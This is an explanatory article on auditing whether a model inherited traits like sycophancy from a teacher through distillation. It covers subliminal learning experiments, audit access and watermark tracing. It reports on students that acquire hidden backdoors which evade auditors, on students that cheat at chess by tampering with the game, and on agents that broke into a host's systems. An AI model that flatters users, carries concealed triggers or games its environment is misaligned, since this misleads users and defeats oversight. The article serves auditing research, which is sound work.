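# Tracing whether a deployed model inherited behavioral traits from another model's outputs

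## The question, the auditor's access and the three claims to keep apart

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often train a new model, called the student, partly on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. This practice, known as distillation, is a cheap way to pass on skills such as step-by-step mathematics. It can also pass on dispositions, such as a favorite animal, a habit of refusing certain questions, or a readiness to agree with the user. A trait is a disposition that shows across many different prompts. Tracing a trait means working backward from a finished model to find which teacher, if any, the trait came from.

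Suppose a deployed assistant flatters its users by praising weak business plans and dropping correct answers when users push back. A rival company's model does the same, and the assistant's developer had an account with that rival. Did the assistant learn its flattery from the rival's outputs?

Researchers call this trait sycophancy, and it is hard to trace because nearly every model has some of it. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models from more than twenty vendors about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. When the user added "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name, agreement rose in 105 of the 106, by 24 points on average. Sycophancy in two models is therefore almost no evidence that one descends from the other.

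### What distillation does to a model

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts a working model's weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation on sampled text as fine-tuning a base model S₀ on pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ = T(xᵢ) is the teacher T's reply. S₀ is the model as it stood before training on the teacher's outputs, and it may be a raw text predictor or a finished chat model. Fine-tuning makes each token of the teacher's reply more probable after the tokens before it. The result is the student S, which anyone who can pay for the teacher's replies can train.

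The other route trains the student on the teacher's token probabilities. At every step, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Sampled text keeps only one token per step. If the teacher gave "great" a probability of 0.6 and "decent" 0.3, the text may contain only "great", while a student trained on the probabilities has to match both numbers. Each example then carries more information about the teacher, but the developer needs the teacher's logits, which usually means owning the teacher or holding its weights. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) passed sycophancy from teacher to student in experiments of this kind, so the suspicion about the flattering assistant is at least plausible.

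Inspecting the training data might not settle the question either. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) repeats the standard example, in which a student comes to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls.

### Three claims

The question about the assistant bundles together three claims:

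- The training claim: the developer trained the student on this teacher's outputs.
- The trait claim: the student has the trait.
- The causal claim: the student has the trait because of that training.

The training claim is about how the student was trained. An auditor can support it with purchase records, or with traces of the teacher's wording in the student's probabilities, without examining flattery.

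The trait claim is about behavior, and the auditor can test it on the student alone, but whether a model counts as sycophantic, for example, can depend on the wording of the prompt. In Parikh's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often than at baseline when the user ended with "right?", and 48 points more often when the user had "settled on" the option. The owl experiments are also ambiguous. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment with a teacher that loves owls can't show whether the student acquired the preference or just became more likely to bring up owls.

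The causal claim is about how this student would behave if the developer had left out the teacher's text or had obtained the same answers from a different teacher. It does not follow from the other two claims.

OLMo 3.1 32B shows why these claims should be kept apart. It is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers replaced older models' answers in the supervised fine-tuning data for the family's chat models with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write about 200,000 simulated conversations about using software tools. So the training claim is true, with OpenAI's models as teachers. The trait claim is also true, since Parikh found that the finished model agrees 36 points more often when the user has stated a preference.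 But Parikh also tested the earlier checkpoints and found that the effect was +19 points both before and after this fine-tuning. It rose to +42 only at the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies and pushes it toward the one marked as better. An auditor who knew about the GPT-4.1 text and saw only the finished model's behavior could easily have attributed that behavior to the fine-tuning text, which appears to be wrong.

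The interval around the second +19 runs from +10 to +28, so the fine-tuning text could still have made a modest contribution. In the preference stage, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote preferred replies, the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote rejected ones, and a GPT model judged further pairs. The checkpoints are therefore evidence against the fine-tuning text as the cause, but they don't rule out these other models. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. In the smaller OLMo 3 7B, the effect went from −1 to +13 at supervised fine-tuning, and in Tulu 3 8B, another open model, it went from +2 to +20. For those two models, the causal claim may well be true in some form, although fine-tuning on any polite assistant's answers might have had the same effect, whether or not that assistant flattered users.

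Sycophancy also has many causes that don't involve a teacher. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, call its source unresolved and measure three candidates. The first is human ratings, which many developers use to train their models. In one widely used dataset, HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent; in another, Community Alignment, the two figures were almost equal. The second is automated judges. When they trained a small Llama model against grading rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the rubrics suppressed those values. They had picked the values to bring the effect out, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but gives little indication of how large the effect usually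 is.

The largest effect required no training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Two companies that give their assistants a memory of the user could therefore end up with the same flattery even if they share no training data.

### What the auditor can reach

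How much of this an auditor can sort out depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Send prompts and read answers | Anyone with an account, including regulators and outside researchers |
| Replies with token probabilities | Also read the probability of each token and, on some systems, score a text of the auditor's own | Users of some paid interfaces; anyone, if the weights are public |
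| Weights | Run the model privately, read its internal activations, edit it | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Weights plus the base model | Compare the model before and after fine-tuning | The developer; outsiders only where both models are public |
| The teacher's own records | Look up which accounts sent which prompts and what came back | The teacher's company |

Outsiders mostly have the access described in the table's top row. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes external researchers as often limited to prompts and replies, while a company's internal teams may see everything. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the same limits for regulators who investigate after an incident. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports different levels of sycophancy through a model's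 programming interface (API) and its chat window, so testing one does not substitute for testing the other. A company that deploys someone else's model doesn't fit neatly into the table. It lacks the weights but has the system prompts, the logs and any stored documents, which are enough to check whether the flattery comes from a user profile.

Token probabilities are getting harder to obtain from the leading closed models. According to an error message quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the company's interface does not support them for reasoning models. On Google's forum, a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Several of the best tracing tests start from token probabilities, and they usually need the probability that the suspect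 model assigns to text the auditor supplies. An interface that reports probabilities only for the model's own replies does not provide this.

Companies resist giving auditors more access, citing trade secrets and privacy, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*. They report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices, and they could not query the main model involved. But more access does not always improve an audit. When Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot lies by language models, access to a single hidden layer produced the crucial gain, and additional layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies. They did not study lineage, so this result is only a caution for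 tracing.

The base model has its own row because access to it changes what the auditor can compare. Rawat and colleagues found that scoring a teacher's text with the suspect alone is unreliable, since some text is easy for any model to predict. An earlier checkpoint's score shows how easy the text already was, so subtracting it leaves a result closer to the effect of the later training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a model's lineage and checkpoint history as a separate item for auditors to request, alongside the weights.

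The teacher's records are a different kind of evidence, and the industry's public accusations of distillation in 2026 rely on them. They can show that somebody bought a million replies, but not what the buyer did with the replies, let alone how they affected the buyer's model. Access is also uneven in a typical dispute. The teacher's company has the logs and the teacher but only replies from the student, the student's developer has the reverse, and an independent auditor may have only replies from both.

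### Innocent models and control students

At any level of access, a tracing test computes a number from the suspect model, and the auditor has to judge whether a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs would have produced it too. The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train the suspect model on this teacher's outputs. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a number that is at least as strong a sign of such training as the one observed. The auditor sets a threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of models not trained on the teacher's outputs whose numbers fall beyond it.

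None of these is the probability that the suspect is innocent. Suppose an auditor tests 100 models, 10 of which learned from the teacher, with a test that detects 8 of the 10 and has a false positive rate of 5 percent. The test will also flag four or five of the other 90, so about a third of the models it flags are innocent.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent models that a test would wrongly accuse, but an auditor typically has only one model, the suspect. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, show why this is a problem for membership tests, which try to establish whether a given text was in a model's training data. Suppose that, through luck in training, half of all models that never saw a certain document predict it perfectly anyway, while all of them do badly on every other unseen document. The rule "accuse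 if the prediction is good" would then wrongly accuse half of these models. Yet an auditor who checked the rule by running the one available model on other unseen documents would find no false alarms. Measuring the rate properly would require training many models without the document. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, because the training set is secret and each run is very expensive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership tests on ordinary text cannot bound the false positive rate for such models. Their exceptions include data that its owner seeded with random markers beforehand.

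Flattery fails the same check more obviously. Testing for descent from one particular teacher by whether a model "agrees more once the user has stated a preference" would have flagged 105 of Parikh's 106 models.

A tiny p-value can still mislead if it tests the wrong null hypothesis. Rawat and colleagues measure the best-matching teacher's lead over the runner-up. They note that with about 200 prompts even a negligible lead can differ significantly from zero, including in models that nobody distilled, so they test the lead against a threshold set on models of known history. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) raises a related concern that methods that infer descent from similar outputs are not always reliable and lack the control over false positives that an exact p-value gives.

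Many experiments summarize a detector with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor basis for accusing anyone. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still score a few negative cases above most of the positive ones.

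For the causal claim, the innocent model has to be a control student. Researchers keep the base model, prompts and training settings the same and change only the teacher, using one that lacks the trait. If the student flatters and the control does not, the teacher's trait caused the difference. If both flatter equally, the cause is something they share, perhaps the base model or the prompts. The OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 figures lack this comparison.

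Control students also show when a threshold is badly set. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports on students of two teachers whose text carried a hidden statistical mark. The detector flagged 79.2 and 81.1 percent of these students' texts, against 1.4 and 1.3 percent for control students of unmarked teachers. The control rates were slightly above the 1 percent target, so the paper recommends including controls when setting the threshold for an audit of distilled students. Madl uses clean "placebo" students for the same purpose.

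A control student is hard to make because it requires the base model, the training recipe, the money for another run and a version of the teacher without the trait. The developer of a deployed assistant might be able to assemble all of these. An outsider can at best build a small imitation of the pipeline, and then has to argue that the imitation behaves like the original.

For any attempt to trace a trait, then, there are five things to find out:

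- What signal does the test read: the replies, the probabilities, the weights or the account logs?
- What access does it need, and does the person making the accusation have it?
- With what does it compare the suspect: chance, other companies' models, an earlier checkpoint or a control student?
- How often does it accuse an innocent model, and on which innocent models did the researchers measure that?
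- Does a positive result support the training claim, the trait claim or the causal claim?

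## The owl experiments: traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can inherit a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs don't display it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 with a teacher model that favored owls but wrote only numbers. An auditor therefore can't safely rule out inheritance by reading the outputs. In the case of the flattering assistant, finding no flattery in the rival's replies would not be enough reason to drop the case.

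### The experiment

Several groups have repeated the owl experiment with open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and kept close to the original procedure:

1. The researchers turn the chat model into a teacher by giving it a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) to the effect that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
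2. They ask the teacher to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and continue until they have 10,000 clean ones.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same chat model on the clean lists, without the owl instruction.
5. They ask this student 50 questions along the lines of "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the replies that contain "owl".

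The share of replies containing "owl" rose from 1.3 percent before training to 21.4 percent in the best student. With other animals, the same procedure raised the rate from 4.7 to 71.9 percent for eagles and from 9.5 to 39 percent for cats, but had no effect for dolphins. Meta's Llama 3.1 acquired almost no preference for any of the three animals tested on it.

Training on numbers of any kind might shift a model's answers about animals, so the comparison needs a control student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained controls on numbers that the same teacher model generated before it acquired its preference for an animal. They used Pythia-160M, a very small open research model, and three sibling models. The teacher's preferred animal became 29 to 47 percentage points more probable in the students than in the controls, while nine other animals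 together lost 1 or 2 points. In this laboratory setting, the teacher's preference caused the difference.

### Why a student with the same starting weights moves toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues' explanation concerns a single small training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates it. The teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. Given a prompt x, a model with weights θ assigns scores f(θ, x) to the possible next tokens. The teacher's scores, f(θ₀ + Δ, x), therefore differ from the untrained student's, f(θ₀, x), by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how much each score changes per unit change in each weight.

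Suppose the student learns by reducing half the average squared difference between its scores and the teacher's. Starting at θ₀, one gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by

δ ≈ ηMΔ, where M is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the training prompts.

The inner product of the two changes shows whether the student's step goes the teacher's way:

Δ · δ ≈ η × (average of ‖J(x)Δ‖²) ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student never steps away from the teacher. It steps partly toward the teacher whenever the trait has altered the teacher's scores on the training prompts, even if those prompts have nothing to do with owls. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step that lowered some "owl loss", then Δ points down the slope of that loss, and the student's step lowers the loss too. Language models train with cross-entropy instead of squared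 error, so M becomes the Fisher information matrix, which measures changes in the predicted probabilities, and the inner product still can't be negative.

Because the two models start from the same weights, Δ is the only difference between them, so the student's whole correction concerns the trait. The shared starting point also means that a change in the weights has the same effect in both models. The argument doesn't apply to models with different starting weights, so it doesn't rule out traits passing between them.

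The theory also covers only the first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same alignment at the weights the student reaches later. Even the first step points only roughly toward the teacher, because M stretches some directions and shrinks others. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) finds that a single step recovers the teacher's direction poorly, and that mathematically undoing the distortion improves the recovery substantially. Ordinary training undoes the distortion gradually, but as it does, noise from the sampled tokens that is barely visible in the first gradient can come to dominate the result. Averaging out that noise takes a lot of data.

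Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) approach the same question through the data in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. For each reply, they calculate the model's log-probability for that reply with the owl prompt and subtract its log-probability with neutral prompts. Averaged over everything an owl-prompted teacher might write, this gap equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average is therefore never negative, although the gap for a single list of numbers can be positive or negative.

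The individual lists are therefore poor evidence. In four settings, the correlation between a reply's gap and the movement it caused in one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. After 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85. Some of that increase comes from averaging, since the early figures come from comparing 1,000 single replies and the later ones from comparing ten students, each trained on a group of replies with similar gaps. But the trait also passes to the student in roughly this way, as thousands of tiny effects add up, most of them individually indistinguishable from noise.

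### What carries the trait

None of this identifies what in a list like "412, 533, 654" carries a preference for owls. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement as an explanation. A language model's last layer converts an internal vector into scores for a vocabulary with many times more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so raising one token's score also changes others. If "owl" and "087" are coupled in this way, a teacher that favors "owl" will write "087" more often, and training a student on those numbers will make it favor "owl" too.

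*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt this. First, Simon Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the preference still passed to the student. Second, a student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its least favorite animal, although making the word "cat" more likely in every context should make that answer more likely too. The second result also suggests that students acquire a real preference, not just a tendency to mention the animal.

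Schrodi and colleagues instead located the signal in divergence tokens. These are the tokens at the few positions where an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher, continuing the same list, would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports their main finding that excluding these rare positions from training removes most of the transfer.

Blank and colleagues studied what the training changes inside the student. They first computed a steering vector for the teacher, a direction that can be added to a model's activations (the internal vectors it computes while processing and generating text) to shift its behavior. To get this vector, they subtracted the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average under the trait prompt. When they removed this direction from a teacher with the trait prompt, its numbers passed on almost none of the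 trait. When they added it to a model without the trait prompt, that model's numbers transmitted the trait. Training on a prompted teacher's numbers moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and resetting the student along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behavior.

This account also explains why preferences for some animals do not transfer. Steering the original model toward raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make it favor them, and none of these four preferences passed to students. Across 16 animals, steering success and transfer success had a correlation of 0.75.

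The divergence-token account concerns where the signal sits in the data, and the steering-vector account concerns what the student learns from it, so the two are compatible. For simple preferences, the steering vector looks like the best-supported explanation of what the student learns, but it is incomplete. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the full cat preference in Qwen. Tang and colleagues compared 102 teachers and found that the strength of the teacher's own preference accounted for 74 percent of the variation in how the students ranked. Adding steerability improved that by 0.3 points.

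Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lies in number frequencies alone. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in 1-billion-weight versions of OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had largely eliminated the effect. The Pythia result should be discounted somewhat because the teachers in that comparison had learned to stop early and wrote little more than one number per reply, so there was hardly any order for the random drawing to remove.

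*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that trait transfer ultimately comes from accidental connections in the weights. Adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student share made transfer considerably stronger.

### Does it need LoRA?

Most of these experiments fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small correction:

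W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices. Their shared dimension r, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets the correction's size. When Nief and colleagues varied the rank, mentions of owls rose from 0.8 percent of replies at rank 2 to 10.9 percent at rank 8 and 21.4 percent at rank 64, then fell to 2.1 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, where training can change every weight. Blank and colleagues also saw no effect under full fine-tuning in three models. They added that the effect also needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the training step separately for each weight.

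Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't hold generally, so asking whether the developer used LoRA may not be enough for an auditor. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate several hundred times higher than Adam's, LoRA students acquired the preference at least as strongly. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer it with AdamW (a variant of Adam) at any of eight learning rates, but did with plain gradient descent, although more weakly. These students' error in predicting ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token, which is severe damage for a language model.

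The null results may have more to do with the training recipe than with LoRA. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples and a single learning rate, so their curve may partly show which LoRA ranks worked well with that learning rate. Tang and colleagues cite other experiments in which full fine-tuning passed a trait on, though in one case this took far more data. LoRA apparently makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't necessary for it. A developer who fully fine-tunes on a million replies is using far more data than the experiments that produced the null results.

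### Different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and the first-order argument made a shared base model seem necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this by changing one shared property at a time: the random starting weights, the order of the training data, the training text, the model's size and its architecture. For every pair of models, they trained students with many settings. They counted a run only if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student for that pair did.

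| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
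| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is far above chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs beat every control, while randomly relabeling runs and controls would produce more than 229 such runs only 5 percent of the time. So no single shared property is necessary for a trait to pass between models. The gains are small, though, and the medians overstate them because they exclude the 86 percent of cross-architecture runs that did not beat every control. The percentages also depend on which training settings the researchers tried, so 14 percent is not the probability that a commercial student inherits a trait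 from an unrelated teacher. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language.

The results change when the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, it passed more strongly than it did from a teacher built from the student's own base model. Some of this transfer is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the teacher's probabilities include its raised probability for the word "bear". For one pair of models of different sizes, the researchers trained the student using only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, with animal names removed, and almost none of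 the preference passed.

Ordinary prose may also carry traits between model families more easily than number lists do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment toward Catholicism, New York City and Stalin, among others, passed between families through normal-looking text. Such text can contain faint hints that a filter misses, so it demonstrates the effect less cleanly than number lists do, but it is much closer to the data developers buy.

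### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Like a favorite animal, a bias toward a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions is a very simple trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that this bias passed in 7 of 8 models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 points. Liu and colleagues trained a student on number lists from a teacher with a malicious persona, and 29.55 percent of the student's valid replies were then misaligned.

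*Beyond Owls* tests whether more complicated dispositions can pass from teacher to student, using newer Qwen models for both. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 general instructions and filtered out anything about counting or spelling. Training on the remaining answers raised students' letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 percent. A control student trained on the untuned model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 percent. When the researchers restricted LoRA in both teacher and student to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, student accuracy reached 59.8 percent.

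The next experiment tested whether a student could learn a skill it entirely lacked, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the skill, and its predictions explained 92 percent of the variation in the outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's word lists and general answers explained 38 percent, compared with 27 percent for a simple linear formula. The skill transferred only when the student was trained on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each step. A student trained on sampled text learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

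These skills are also hard to explain with the steering-vector account. A vector that the researchers optimized directly for the random-network task matched the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs halfway between them it dropped to 11 percent, compared with 29 percent for the student.

The most worrying case for auditors is the backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names or no names. The behavior also extended to female names that the teacher had not trained on. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could easily test such a student and find nothing. The backdoor still passed when students were trained on sampled tokens instead of probabilities, but this took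 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17 percent before falling to 8.5 percent.

In the last experiment, the teacher was a model steered to cheat at chess, in an environment where it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games. The original model tried in 10.9 percent, and controls trained on numbers from unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried in at most 7.3 percent. Each student played only 64 games per test, but all three ended up trying to cheat in at least 50 percent of games.

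The researchers present these results as proof that such transfer can happen, but they don't know why it is strong in some setups and weak in others. The transfer also failed between different base models. NVIDIA's Nemotron, trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control, although it learned the task well when they trained it directly.

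### What an auditor can rule out

If the developer of the flattering assistant proves that it bought only worked mathematics solutions from the rival, and the auditor finds no flattery in them, that wouldn't refute the causal claim, and neither would stricter filtering. In the token-probability experiments, Tang and colleagues excluded text that named any of 98 animals or used words associated with the target, but the preferences still passed. A judge model checked a sample of the remaining passages from runs with bears, cats, dogs and eagles, and found possible references to the target animal in only 0.29 percent of them, compared with 0.09 percent for controls.

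The identity of the base model is more informative. If the two companies fine-tuned the same open model, inheritance through unrelated text is a serious possibility. If each trained its own model from scratch, it is much less likely, and judging by the number-list results, the usual effect would be a few points, too little to explain heavy flattery. The auditor would need to establish that the base models are the same, because a shared training recipe is not enough. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original starting weights and data order, and transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that had seen the data in different orders.

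Students also sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, as Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. Testing only for the exact trait could therefore miss a real inheritance, but broadening the test to include similar traits would falsely flag more models.

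If an auditor rebuilt the pipeline on a small scale and the trait didn't pass, that would be weak evidence that the deployed model hadn't inherited it. Nief and colleagues found that the outcome depended much more on which batch of numbers the teacher happened to write than on the random seed used in training, and that a student often showed the trait only under the system prompt it had trained with. A rebuild with a different batch of numbers or a different system prompt could therefore fail to show the trait even if the deployed model did inherit it.

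## Marking a teacher's outputs so that training on them leaves a trace

A teacher's company can hide a secret random pattern in the teacher's text before releasing it, and a student trained on that text picks up a faint version of the pattern. The company can then calculate how often a model that never trained on the text would match the pattern equally well by chance, which avoids the unknown false positive rate of membership tests. Researchers call such a pattern a radioactive mark, by analogy with the tracers used in medicine.

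### Marked images

The idea began with image classifiers. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, worked with networks that turn an image x into a list of d numbers, its features φ(x). The network then picks the class whose weight vector w gives the largest product w·φ(x). The mark works like this:

1. For each class, the owner of the images draws a random direction u in the d-dimensional feature space and keeps it secret.
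2. The owner alters the pixels of that class's images very slightly, so that their features shift along u. The labels stay correct, and a viewer can't see the change.
3. Somebody trains a classifier on the images. Training builds w partly out of the features of that class, so w tilts toward u.
4. The owner computes the cosine of the angle between w and u, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

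If the developer never used the marked images, w does not depend on u. The owner drew u uniformly from all directions, so the cosine between u and w has the same distribution for every such w, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. ResNet-18, the main network in the experiments, has d = 512 features, so the standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044, and a cosine of 0.2 would be about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. Because the randomness comes from the owner's draw, the owner can calculate the false positive rate without training any models without the marked images for comparison.

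A network trained from scratch arranges its features differently, so the owner first has to use unmarked images to map them back to the original ones. Even then, marking 1 percent of the training images gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. Two networks trained only on unmarked images gave nonsignificant p-values of 0.15 and 0.51. Without access to the weights, Sablayrolles and colleagues could compare the network's error on marked and unmarked images, but that test required marking about 20 percent of the training images. When the network reported its full output probabilities, they could instead train a second network on those outputs and examine its weights. This worked when at least 2 percent of the first network's training images were marked.

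The mark can pass from one network to the next, so a positive result may come from an earlier ancestor and not from the model's immediate teacher.

### Marked text

A language model constantly makes arbitrary choices between words, and a company can hide a pattern in those choices. In the best-known scheme, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", a random-looking share of the vocabulary. The teacher adds a fixed bonus to the logits of the green tokens before choosing the next token. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so the scheme doesn't favor any word overall, and a reader without the key sees ordinary text.

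The scheme was designed to recognize machine-written text, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that it also leaves a trace in students trained on that text. Such a student becomes slightly more likely to choose a green token when the few tokens before it match those in the marked text. To test a suspect model, the teacher's owner collects the suspect's token choices, recomputes the green list for each one and counts how many are green.

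Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step and the owner scores 10,000 tokens. A model that wasn't trained on the marked outputs should produce about 2,500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. If the suspect model produces 2,700, or 27 percent, z = 200/43.3 ≈ 4.6. A model without that training would score that high about twice in a million tests. The same 27 percent among only 1,000 tokens would give z ≈ 1.5, which is weak evidence. The excess of green tokens in a student's output is usually small, so the owner has to score a lot of text.

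In the main experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and the student was the older Llama-1-7B. Sander and colleagues varied the share of marked text in this fine-tuning set and tested the student under two kinds of access:

- With an open model, the owner feeds marked text through the student and scores the token that the student considers most likely at each position.
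- With a closed model, the owner sends prompts and scores the replies. It helps to score only tokens whose preceding tokens also occur in the teacher's marked text, since the student can't have learned anything about the other green lists. The experiment used roughly 10,000 queries.

The owner may also know which text the student was trained on, for example because the developer bought it through an identifiable account. Otherwise the owner has to use fresh marked text of a similar kind.

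| Access to the student | Training text known | Training text unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Replies only | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

With an open model, a mark in 5 percent of the training text was enough even when the owner had none of that text. In the flattery case, the rival would have only the model's replies, and whether 1 percent or 10 percent would be enough depends on whether the rival's logs identify the buyer. These percentages are shares of one small fine-tuning set. A commercial model goes through far more training, and the experiment doesn't show what share of it would have to carry the mark.

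Detection also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the green list and on the language tested. In a closed-model test, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, but about 0.04 when it depended on four, because a student rarely sees the same four tokens twice. For a similar reason, a student trained on marked English text gave p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages.

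### Why the owner must remove repeated text

The binomial calculation treats every scored token as a separate draw with a 25 percent chance of being green. Repetition breaks this assumption. A given key fixes whether the phrase "in order to" ends in a green token, so a model that writes it 500 times has provided only one draw. The owner should therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and next token once.

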